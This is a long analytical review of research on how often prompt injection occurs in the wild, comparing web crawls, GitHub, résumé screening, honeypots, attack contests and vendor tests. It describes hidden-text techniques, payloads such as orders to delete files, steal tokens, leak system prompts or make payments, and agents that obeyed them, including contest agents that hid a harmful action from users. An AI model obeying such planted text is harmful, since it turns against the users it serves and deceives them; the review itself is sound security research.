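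Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. They used a stricter standard, counting hidden text as an attack only if it tried to make somebody else's agent act against that person's interests. Among about 143 million issues, proposed code changes and comments, they found 2,281 hidden texts meant for AI systems, or 16 per million posts. Only 43 were attacks, or about one per 3.3 million posts. Two thirds of the hidden texts were notes that projects had left for their own agents.

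### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read every answer and found that the model had followed the injection in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
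|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate for any class of model was 8%, an average over three small models reading plain text, so one of them may have had a higher rate. Plain text is riskier because converting a page to it removes the code that marks an instruction as hidden, and the instruction then looks like part of the article. The low rates in the last two rows are less reassuring than they seem, because those formats are long and many runs failed when the page didn't fit into the model's working memory.

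The 8% also depends on the injections and the task. Most of the texts were crude, and a model that only writes summaries can't do much damage. When Zscaler gave 26 models a web browser and a payment tool and sent them to the fake software site, four of them paid. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models acting as the targeted agents, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. These results can't be compared directly with Khodayari's, because Zscaler counted models that failed one test, and the GitHub attacks were written for particular agents. They do show that attacks can succeed more than 8% of the time when the target is better chosen.

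### A 32% rise from an unknown number

Google searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It looked for common injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks, such as an order to tweet like a bird. Others asked AI systems to add context to a summary, recommend a business or stay away. One lured AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

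Google labelled only two kinds of planted instructions as malicious, those meant to steal data and those meant to destroy files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes data-stealing instructions that tell an AI to collect credentials and email them to the attacker. Google found few of these, and saw mostly individual site authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking.

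Google gives no absolute counts for any category, so the 32% rise in malicious injections could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the cases were independent, the first scan would need to have found at least about 90 cases for a 32% rise to exceed the usual margin for chance. The real threshold is probably higher, because one person can add the same text to many pages.

The number of malicious pages also depends on the size of the archive. If the November 2025 version held 2.2 billion pages and the February 2026 version 2.9 billion (invented figures within Google's range), the number of malicious pages would rise by 32% with no change in their share of all pages. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of pages.

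Khodayari and colleagues have evidence about timing too, though it can't settle whether injections are increasing. They looked up earlier copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive:

| Time before October 2025 | Archived pages that already had an injection |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 93% |
| 6 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 66% |

The apparent growth may come from the sampling. The sample includes only pages that had an injection in October 2025, so it leaves out any page whose owner removed one in August. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in the pages' HTML elements had gone, for example because a job listing had closed. The table could look the same if new injections were only replacing old ones and the total stayed constant.

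Nakibly and Babo's figures for GitHub are easier to interpret because they include a denominator. From June to September 2026, the rate rose from 7.0 to 15.4 findings per million new issues and proposed code changes, so GitHub's 55% growth can't explain the increase. But much of the increase came from projects' notes to their own agents, which grew fivefold, so the rise in injections doesn't necessarily mean that attacks rose.

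### What lies behind "actively weaponized"

Unit 42 wrote that indirect injection was being "actively weaponized". Its main example is a scam page that advertises military glasses. The page contains 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement, hidden using methods that range from invisible text to encoded commands. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system.

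The page is strong evidence that fraudsters have tried this. Unit 42's catalogue of 22 techniques doesn't indicate how common the attacks are. Unit 42 illustrates many of the techniques with this one page.

Near the end of its article, Unit 42 breaks its detections down by the attacker's aim:

| Aim | Severity, according to Unit 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce irrelevant output | Low | 28.6% |
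| Destroy data | Critical | 14.2% |
| Get past AI content moderation | High | 9.5% |
| Keep AI assistants from processing a page | Medium | 8.1% |
| Promote a malicious site | High | 8.1% |
| Make unauthorized payments | High | 6.2% |
| Others | Various | 24.8% |

A description attached to the chart gives 5.5% for content moderation instead of 9.5%. The higher figure is probably correct, because the shares then add up to 99.5% rather than 95.5%.

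Unit 42 doesn't give the number of detections behind these percentages, but a reader can work out a minimum from two other figures. Addresses ending in .dev made up 4.3% of the affected addresses, and those ending in .org made up 4.0%. Two different whole numbers can give rounded shares this close only if the total is more than 250. The figures don't set an upper limit.

It is also unclear whether Unit 42 counted prompts or pages. If it counted prompts, the scam page counts 24 times instead of once. In a set of a few hundred prompts, that page alone could account for much of the 9.5% for content moderation.

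Unit 42 also doesn't explain how pages got into its telemetry. A security company probably examines more suspicious sites than a general web archive does, which would raise the share of dangerous injections. That may be why data destruction makes up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections, while command injection, which includes orders to delete files or database tables, makes up only 1% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found (157 of 15,387). Their many header injections don't explain the gap, because even if all 157 were outside the headers, they would be only about 2% of the 7,500 non-header injections.

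### One text, three labels

Differences in labelling also explain much of the difference in tone:

| Planted text | Khodayari and colleagues | Google | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to delete files | Offensive | Malicious, but unlikely to succeed | Critical severity |
| A request not to use the page | Defensive | Deterrence | Low or medium severity |
| An order to recommend a business | Offensive | Search engine optimization | Medium severity, or high for a malicious site |

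Unit 42 rates severity by the harm an attacker seems to intend, since defenders rarely see which injections work. It therefore rates an order to delete a database as critical even if no AI system would obey it. Google considered the chance of success and grouped its file-deletion example with the other crude experiments. Both approaches are reasonable, and Unit 42's suits a company deciding what its agents must never do, but severity labels don't show how much harm is occurring.

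The same data can produce different headlines depending on the labels chosen. In Unit 42's breakdown, the named aims with high or critical severity add up to 38%. Under Google's narrower definition of malicious, only data destruction, at 14.2%, would clearly count, along with any data theft among the "others".

At least one text, an order to print the word "cabbage" five million times, appears in two of the studies, one by Unit 42 and one by Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42 rates its severity as low and describes the intent behind such texts as playful, protective or non-malicious, while Khodayari and colleagues class it as offensive.

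Some of the industry's other reports may describe the same pages. The security company Forcepoint published ten injections in the same week as Google, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) says one contained a complete PayPal transaction and another used a page's metadata to steer agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. Unit 42 had described a PayPal demand and a Stripe donation request in metadata seven weeks earlier. If these are the same pages, the two companies' reports of them count as one observation.

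### Nine requests for a system prompt

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, of which only nine (0.06%), on six pages, tried to obtain a system prompt. In Lakera's data, which combine customers' traffic with data from a hacking game, nearly 60% of attacks did.

The attacker's position explains much of this. Someone who plants a request on a web page, unlike someone who types it into a chatbot, usually doesn't see the AI's answer, because it goes to the AI's user. One of the planted texts tells the AI to reveal its system prompt, which wouldn't help the site's author. Another asks the AI to email the prompt along with a limerick about cheese, which works only if the AI can send email. Site owners who want to spoil a scraper's data or promote a product don't need to see the AI's answer.

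The phrase list could have missed some requests, although the team included phrases for extracting an AI's context. If the search missed 99 out of every 100 injections seeking a system prompt and none of the others, there would be 900 such injections, and their share would still be only 5.5%. Their share would reach 60% only if the search had caught about one in 2,600 of them.

Web scans and filters also count different things. A scan counts a planted text once, but a filter could record it 1,000 times if 1,000 customers' agents opened the page.

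Both figures can therefore be right, but the share for all attacks depends on the ratio of direct to indirect ones, which no one has measured. If Lakera's 60% held for all direct attacks and the web scan's 0.06% held for all indirect ones, the overall share would be 54% with nine direct attacks for every indirect one, and 6% with nine indirect attacks for every direct one. Lakera's figure is more useful to the operator of a public chatbot, while the web scan is more useful to the developer of a browsing agent.

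Even collections of web pages differ widely. System-prompt theft made up 3% of Chen and colleagues' collection, about 50 times its share in Khodayari's, perhaps partly because the Chen team's classifier could catch requests that a phrase list misses. Unit 42 lists system-prompt leakage among the aims it observed, but not among the most common ones, so its share was presumably below 6.2%, the smallest share Unit 42 reports.

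### Places and wordings that web scans miss

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that ask crawlers to stay away, which excludes most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X. Google left social media for a separate study. Emails, private documents and internal company pages aren't in a public archive, although many assistants routinely read them. A site can also show an injection only to visitors it recognizes as AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page.

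Other injections are in the archive but don't match the phrases. The lists consist of English expressions, so they miss injections in most other languages, and they can't find instructions inside images. On the scam page, Unit 42 found commands with Cyrillic letters in place of identical-looking Latin ones, commands split between several page elements, and commands that a script assembles after the page has loaded. Unit 42 also describes instructions added to the end of a link to a legitimate site, which a scan of that site's pages would not find.

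Nakibly and Babo tested a list of 3,721 phrases, much like Khodayari's, on a month of GitHub activity. After they removed text by repository owners and AI review tools, 123 candidates remained, and 116 were false alarms, including many from people discussing prompt injection. They switched to searching for text that GitHub hides from human readers, whatever its wording, and then used AI models and manual review to determine its purpose. This method misses instructions in visible text, which was the most common form of delivery in Unit 42's telemetry, at 37.8%.

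Attackers on GitHub can also be more careful than the web scans suggest. In July 2026, three months after Google described injections on the web as unsophisticated, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. In a hidden comment, they told the project's AI agent for spotting duplicate reports to copy an access token, using a tool the agent really had. About one in five of the 43 GitHub attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the projects first. Someone planting instructions on a web page rarely knows which AI will read it, so they can't tailor an attack in the same way.

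## A study of one hiring platform's résumés

Web scans miss documents people upload to private systems, such as job applications. Zhang and colleagues (six academics and an executive of the recruiting-software company hireEZ) searched nearly 200,000 résumés from the company's databases for hidden text, after hireEZ had removed names and contact details. The team published how many résumés it searched and how often its detectors were wrong, which most of the vendors discussed so far haven't done. Readers can therefore test its main finding, that about 1% of résumés carry a hidden prompt injection.

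| | Matching product | Employers' systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source | hireEZ's Applicant Match, which compares applicants with a job | Applicant-tracking software from several providers |
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés searched | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Résumés flagged | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Flagged résumés with hidden data but no instruction | 90.5% | 95.7% |

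### Two ways to find hidden text

The team's main detector first applies four rules to the text in a PDF file. It picks out text that meets any of these conditions:

- The font is smaller than about 4 points.
- The color is within 15 units of the background color, on a scale where black and white are about 442 units apart.
- The area around the text looks almost uniform when the software draws the page.
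- The text leaves almost no ink, covering less than 1.5% of its area.

About 2% of résumés contain such text. GPT-5 then receives only the suspicious excerpts and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate AI screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. One manipulative excerpt is enough to flag the résumé.

The second detector draws each page as an image, as a recruiter would see it, and separately extracts all the text that a machine can read. GPT-5 then compares the two to find text missing from the image. This can catch hiding methods that the four rules don't cover, but GPT-5 sometimes flags visible text as hidden. Running this detector on every résumé would also have cost about $2,680, compared with $20 for the rule-based detector. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the rule-based detector for all their published rates and the image comparison as a check.

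Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés from the matching product. The team then reviewed samples by hand:

| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Reviewed | Real injections among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The team used these reviews to estimate each detector's precision, the fraction of its flags that are correct. If 60% of the 276 "rules only" flags are real injections, about 683 of the rule-based detector's 793 flags are correct, a precision of 86.1%. The estimate for the image comparison was 92.7%.

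### How far off the 1% could be

Zhang and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds because the detector may have missed some injections. But the rates also include the detector's false alarms. If 86.1% of the 993 flags in the matching product's data are correct, that product's rate falls from 1.19% to 1.03%.

The published rate is a lower bound only if the detector missed more injections than it raised false alarms. Among the 62,029 résumés, it raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 injections that the image comparison caught. For the rate to be a lower bound, both methods must have missed about 70 more injections, or roughly one in every 900 résumés that neither flagged.

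The review of 100 unflagged résumés is much too small to detect rare misses. Even if 1% of the unflagged résumés held an injection, which would nearly double the true rate, a random 100 would contain none 37% of the time. Finding none in 100 rules out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above about 3% among unflagged résumés. At 3%, about 4% of all the résumés would carry an injection.

The overlap between the detectors suggests that they missed far fewer injections. The ecologists' calculation gives 683 × 558 / 517, or about 737 injections in total, only 13 more than the two detectors found together. This estimate may be too low, because both detectors rely on GPT-5 to classify hidden text as deliberate and so may miss the same injections. The true rate is probably close to 1%, but it could be lower than the published figures.

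The team gives 95% confidence intervals for subgroups of applicants but not for the two overall rates. The rate for PhD holders in the matching product's data, 0.56%, is based on seven flagged résumés, so its interval is wide, from about 0.3% to 1.2%. The same formula gives intervals of 1.12% to 1.27% for the matching product as a whole and 0.86% to 0.97% for the employers' systems. These intervals are narrow because they account only for random sampling error. Correcting the matching product's rate for false alarms moves it outside its interval.

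The 86.1% precision may not apply to all the résumés, either. The team didn't measure precision on the employers' systems, whose résumés go back to 2019. The review also left out the quarter of the matching product's résumés that one detector failed to process, many of them unusually long.

### Whether a hidden skill list is an injection

Most of the flagged résumés contain no command to an AI system. One applicant hid the line "Build Tools: Ant, Maven, Gradle", and others hid certificates or requirements copied from the job posting. Zhang and colleagues call this data injection. They suggest it is popular because much screening software sorts a résumé into fields and matches keywords, so a hidden skill can raise an applicant's score where a command like "Hire Me" would have no effect.

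If only hidden instructions count, the rates drop by a factor of ten or more:

| What counts as an injection | Matching product | Employers' systems |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data or instructions | 1.19% | 0.91% |
| Hidden instructions only | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Instructions that tell the AI to ignore its task, at most | 0.08% | 0.03% |

The last row is an upper limit because about 60% of the instructions combine several techniques, and some of these combinations may not include a phrase like "ignore previous instructions". A search for such phrases, like the one Khodayari and colleagues ran on web pages, would miss at least 93% of the résumés that Zhang and colleagues counted.

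Other definitions of prompt injection differ on whether a hidden skill list counts. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers any input, visible or not, that changes a model's behavior or output in unintended ways, which could include hidden skills. But *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), which two of the résumé study's authors co-wrote, requires the application to carry out the attacker's task instead of its own. A model that reads a hidden list of programming languages is still doing the employer's task, but with information the recruiter can't see.

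*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), written with Microsoft's security team, describes prompt injection as an attacker inserting instructions. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as self-promotional text that adds no new qualifications, which excludes a list of new skills. The law firm Mintz (2026) repeats the 1% figure and adds that more than 90% of the hidden content "wasn't actually prompt injection".

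The broad definition suits an employer who wants to know how many résumés contain something a recruiter can't see. It is a poor measure of how often people try to instruct AI systems, since only about 0.07% of all the résumés contained a hidden instruction. In the employers' systems, the rate under the broad definition was already between 0.6% and 0.8% in 2019, before screening with language models was common. Those applicants were probably trying to fool keyword searches. Job seekers were hiding words such as "Microsoft Excel" in résumés before they hid instructions for chatbots, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025).

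Hidden text doesn't prove that the applicant meant to cheat, although the reviewers looked for signs of intent. Tianlong Chen, a co-author of the study, said that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University news release). The team didn't test whether the injections improved an applicant's chances.

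### A lower rate and seven times as many injections

In the employers' systems, the rate of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the rate fell by about a third between mid-2024 and late 2025. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that injections have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. That is true of 2024 compared with earlier years, but the rate in the employers' systems had returned to its earlier range by the end of 2025.

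Meanwhile, the number of injected résumés in the matching product rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, according to Kingery. The team estimated it by multiplying each month's rate in the sample by the total number of résumés the product received. If the rate fell by a third over the same period, the number of résumés must have grown about tenfold, as in this example:

| Invented volumes | July 2024 | November 2025 |
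|---|---|---|
| Résumés received | 10,000 | 105,000 |
| Share with an injection | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Injected résumés | 150 | 1,050 |

The sevenfold rise therefore comes entirely from the growth in résumés. Reviewers have seven times as many flags to check, but this doesn't show that applicants have become more likely to hide text. Journal de l'Économie's *CV piégés* reported the rise as a 700% increase in prevalence, even though prevalence fell.

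The fall in the rate may not reflect a change in applicants' behavior either. The product grew tenfold in 16 months, so it probably gained many new employers, whose applicants may be less inclined to hide text than those of the earlier employers. The rate fell similarly in the employers' systems, which makes this explanation less likely, though their mix of applicants could have changed too. The team couldn't estimate a total count for those systems because it didn't know how many résumés they received.

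### Two datasets, one company

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their data come from a single platform, but argue that consistent findings across "two independent datasets" strengthen their conclusions. The second dataset does rule out some explanations. The injections can't be peculiar to the matching product, because résumés from other companies' software contain them too. They also can't be a passing trend of 2024, since the older résumés go back to 2019.

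About 1% of résumés in both datasets contain hidden text, but the matching product's rate is 30% higher than that of the employers' systems, a much larger gap than chance would produce with this many résumés. In late 2025 the gap was about 50%. For hidden instructions alone, the matching product's rate is nearly three times as high, partly because the employers' data includes years when few applicants had a chatbot to address.

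The same detector also checked both datasets, so its mistakes affect both. If a popular résumé template contained a harmless invisible line that the detector wrongly flagged, and 0.3% of applicants everywhere used it, both rates would be 0.3 percentage points too high and would still agree equally well. Both datasets also came to the researchers through hireEZ, so their agreement isn't evidence about applicants whose résumés never reach the company.

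Figures from other companies are a better test of that, but they count different things:

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse, a hiring platform | Résumés with a trick, including AI prompts, in the first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm | Résumés with hidden text, among those it scans with AI | about 10% |
| hireEZ's internal tests | Résumés with "hidden or misleading content" | 3% to 5% |
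| Greenhouse's survey | US job seekers who admit using hidden text or prompt injections | 41% |

Greenhouse's 1%, reported by The Star, is encouraging because the platform handles some 300 million applications a year. But Greenhouse may have used a different definition and detector, so its figure isn't a replication. ManpowerGroup's 10% covers only résumés scanned by its new AI system. *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) reports that the company's head of data science put the share of all résumés at probably a "single digit percentage". Even 5% would be several times hireEZ's rate.

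The survey figure, which Fortune (2025) reported, counts people rather than résumés. If all job seekers sent the same number of résumés, an overall rate of 1% would mean that those who admitted to the practice used it in only about one résumé in 40. That seems low for people who think it works, so some respondents may have understood the question more broadly.

Hidden instructions also appear in résumés on another platform, the job site Indeed. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025) printed 13 snippets from real résumés, all of them instructions or requests to an AI. They chose the snippets as examples, so the set doesn't conflict with hireEZ's finding that hidden data are much more common than hidden instructions.

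hireEZ has a commercial interest in the results. Steven Jiang, one of the study's authors, is its chief executive, and Chen was its chief AI scientist while the company collected the data. Both detectors are part of hireEZ's production systems. In November 2025, the last month of the matching product's data, hireEZ (2025) launched a feature that flags hidden text in résumés, and the announcement included the 3% to 5% figure from its internal tests. The study's 1% is less helpful for selling that feature, and the team published the false alarms along with the successes, so there is little sign that this interest inflated the rate.

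hireEZ withholds the résumés for privacy and contractual reasons, so outsiders can't recheck them, but Zhang and colleagues released the code for both detectors. Greenhouse or ManpowerGroup could run that code on their own résumés to find out how much of the difference between 1% and 10% comes from the applicants and how much from the way each company counts.

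## Decoy systems and attack contests

Researchers without customers can still collect attacks by putting a decoy system (a honeypot) online or by inviting people to attack a test system. Either way, the researchers choose what there is to attack, which shapes the attacks they collect.

### How a decoy collects attacks

Most published AI decoys imitate software for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Ollama, a popular program of this kind, doesn't ask for a password. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but many owners open it to the internet. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a decoy that answers like Ollama but has no model behind it. It sends prepared replies after a realistic delay, and a more elaborate version can also do simple sums.

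A decoy has no ordinary users, so nearly every request it receives is suspicious, though not necessarily hostile, whereas a filter vendor has to pick out attacks from millions of ordinary prompts. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) report in *InferD* that a substantial share of the addresses that contacted their decoy over eight weeks belonged to services that scan the whole internet, such as Censys and Shodan. About 71% of the addresses sent only one request.

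### What the 91,403 sessions were

GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions on fake Ollama servers. Two addresses produced most of them in eleven days, and whoever controlled those addresses was looking for misconfigured servers that would give access to commercial models such as GPT-4o. They sent greetings and harmless questions, such as how many states the US has, probably to identify the model behind each server without setting off alarms. None of the prompts that GreyNoise lists is a prompt injection. The sessions are therefore good evidence that people search for unprotected AI servers, but very weak evidence about prompt injection.

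GreyNoise's summary gives neither the number of decoys nor a definition of a session, and the session count depends heavily on that definition. Elzer and colleagues define a session as a series of requests from the same address and software, ending after 30 minutes without a request. Under this rule, two addresses sending requests to one decoy without a break would produce two sessions. Even with breaks, they could produce at most about 1,060 in eleven days, which contain 528 half-hours. GreyNoise counted 80,469. Unless the visitors kept changing the name their software gave, GreyNoise either ran more than 75 decoys or, more probably, counted something closer to single connections.

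Some of the other sessions probably came from researchers. In a second campaign, 62 addresses in 27 countries tried to make the decoys contact an outside server. GreyNoise judged that the people behind it were "Probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters" (people whom companies pay for reporting flaws), because they confirmed their results with a standard research tool. GreyNoise doesn't say how many sessions this campaign produced, but only 10,934 sessions, or 12% of the total, came from outside the two main addresses. The probable researchers therefore hardly affect the headline session count, although they used 62 addresses and the main attacker used two.

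GreyNoise considers the main attacker a professional because the same two addresses had a history of exploiting more than 200 known software flaws. That history is reasonable evidence of hostile intent, and much better evidence than the number of requests alone.

### Whether other decoys confirm the picture

Other companies' decoys recorded similar searches, but some may have come from the same people. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report 35,000 attack sessions on decoys run by Pillar Security between December 2025 and January 2026. They attribute the campaign to a business that resells stolen access to AI models, and they recommend blocking a range of 256 internet addresses. That range includes one of the two main addresses in GreyNoise's data, the source of 30,514 sessions. The two reports total 126,000 sessions, but adding them together may count one attacker twice.

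The companies also define attacks differently. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* describes roughly 60,000 greetings and version checks from 235 addresses between February and June 2026. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports a total of nearly 10,000 "attack attempts" on the company's decoys, so it apparently leaves out most of the greetings and version checks. GreyNoise, by contrast, counted greetings as attack sessions.

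Zenity Labs acknowledges that harmless researchers send such requests too, but suspects a malicious campaign because of the volume and because threat databases had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. But an address may get flagged just for scanning a lot, so the flags don't separate attackers from researchers very well. GreyNoise thought one kind of probing was probably research, while Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* attributes the same kind to "threat actors".

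A few sources dominate the academic decoys as well:

| Decoys | Recorded | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | 91,403 sessions | Two addresses, 88% |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 24,192 requests | Five networks, 61% |
| Elzer and colleagues | 290,887 requests | One address, at least 22% |

Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys for the same 84 days, two in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network, and the results depended heavily on the individual decoy. The busiest received 156,169 requests and the quietest 20,465. The number of addresses that contacted each decoy varied much less, from 717 to 1,423. The four decoys attracted 2,793 different addresses in total, but only 8% of these contacted all four, and no decoy attracted more than 51%. Somebody with a single decoy would therefore have missed at least about half of these addresses, and probably many others that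 none of the four attracted.

### Attacks that decoys attract and attacks they miss

Decoys can show how quickly attackers use a newly published flaw. Zenity recorded attempts to exploit one in LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI models, within five days of its disclosure. Decoys can also capture attackers' tools. Hammouchi and Lenzini received 601 requests carrying a program that steals passwords and access keys. A second version with more features arrived three days after the first, so somebody was evidently still developing it. All 601 requests came from three addresses, and Hammouchi and Lenzini write that one vantage point over a short period "cannot support population-level claims".

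For the attacks that concern most AI application developers, decoys provide much less evidence:

- **Indirect prompt injection.** Elzer and colleagues found none. Their decoy doesn't read web pages or documents for anyone, so an attacker has nowhere to plant an instruction.
- **System-prompt extraction.** Most of the 55,835 prompts their decoys received were sums, greetings and requests to repeat a word. The two categories that cover questions about the system and requests for earlier text make up about 8%, and many of these prompts only ask which model is running. A bare model server has no shop's or bank's instructions to reveal, so this doesn't contradict Lakera's much higher share.
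- **Model extraction.** Someone who wants to copy Claude needs Claude's answers, not a decoy's prepared replies. Hammouchi and Lenzini also imitated the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and created fake access keys for thieves to find, but nobody used one.

*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports prompt injection against decoys that imitate software for building agents. Wiz saw commands run on these decoys and concluded that injected prompts had caused them. It didn't record the prompts, and the one it printed is a reconstruction. The commands are solid evidence of an attack but weaker evidence that prompt injection was the method.

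Where decoys are placed also limits what they can show. According to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, about a third of exposed Ollama servers are on the largest cloud platforms and another third are on home or telecom networks. Decoys in a cloud and a university may miss attackers who look for home computers.

Attackers can also learn to recognize decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI attack agent identified 97% of publicly available decoys when its instructions listed specific clues, and 19% without them. Other researchers have built agents that skip suspected decoys. As such agents spread, the attacks that decoys record will increasingly come from careless attackers.

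### A contest with 464 attackers

Contests avoid the problem of recognition, because everyone knows the target is a test. Lakera's Agent Breaker is one example. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger one, which Gray Swan ran with a prize fund of $40,000. Participants attacked 13 models from late 2025 in scenarios where an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of one message and must get the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it.

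The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. All 13 models failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates depend on which attacks people try. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against every model. Of these, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, five times its rate in the contest, and 2.5% worked against Claude Opus 4.5. The contest rates describe a crowd that includes beginners and failed experiments, while the higher rates from this test describe an attacker who starts with proven attacks. Claude is more robust on both measures, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages.

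*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that when the organizers of an earlier contest replayed selected attacks from it, most agents broke their rules in nearly every type of test after about 10 to 100 attack queries. A beginner without those attacks would probably need more queries.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability "rather than real-world attack frequencies". Participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organizers asked vendors to switch off their extra filters. Real attackers rarely have these advantages. But an attacker who reuses proven attacks can exceed the 8.5% rate, as the 45% shows. The contest also excluded attacks that develop over several turns.

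When nobody breaks a model in a contest scenario, that is weak evidence that the model is safe. Participants never broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. The model received about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario if they were spread evenly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the standard rule that after n independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 324 attempts, that is 0.9%, or one success in about 110 attempts.

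However, contest attempts aren't independent, because people adjust each one based on the last. Kaur therefore counts one person's series of attempts as a single trial. If the 324 attempts came from 20 people (an invented number), the result would be compatible with up to 14% of similar people being able to break the model.

A few people can dominate a contest, much as a few addresses dominate a decoy's records. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of the families each came from a single person. The largest contained 63 successful attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These models might have looked safer if its author hadn't entered.

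### What the organizers decide

Contest data, like data from Lakera's game, can't show what attackers want, because the organizers set the goals. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a paper on another contest, lists earlier contests in which participants had to obtain a secret or make a model print a fixed sentence.

Prizes also affect the form of the attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. Attacks from that contest are likely to be shorter than attacks outside it, so they would be a poor test of Check Point's assumption that indirect injections tend to be long.

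The number of attempts doesn't measure how often real attacks happen either. A bigger prize or better advertising would have attracted more than 464 participants without any change in the danger to companies.

But a fixed set of goals is useful for comparing methods. *GPT-Red* (2026) uses scenarios from Gray Swan's contest to compare human attackers with an AI model trained to find attacks. It describes attacking real systems with incomplete knowledge of how they work as the "ultimate test" of an attacker.

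No published study appears to compare attacks from contests or decoys with attacks on deployed AI systems. Kaur compared two standard sets of test prompts with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found that the prompts and queries were very different, but ordinary queries aren't attacks. As of July 2026, Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead. Zenity has both decoys and customer telemetry and argues that they reveal different things, but it gives no figures comparing them.

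Chen and colleagues' 32,187 pages with real injections now make part of the comparison possible. The contest data are harder to get because Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 successful attacks. All 95 worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models, so they are probably among the weaker ones. The organizers gave the full data to government AI institutes in the UK and the US, which could check whether contest attacks resemble the injections that Perplexity's browser agent encountered.

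## What happened when security vendors' data were compared side by side

No published study appears to have compared two AI security vendors' attack records. Lakera's figure of nearly 60% would be far more convincing if an unrelated vendor had measured something similar. Check Point also reports the finding, but its version is based on Lakera's data.

The closest comparison covers developers' own tests of their products. VentureBeat lined up what four developers had published about prompt injection by spring 2026:

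| Developer | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments, against attackers who adapted to it | 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 with connectors, against attacks OpenAI already knew | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Meta | Guardrail software on a public set of 97 tasks | Attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.75% |
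| Google | No figure for Gemini 3 | None |

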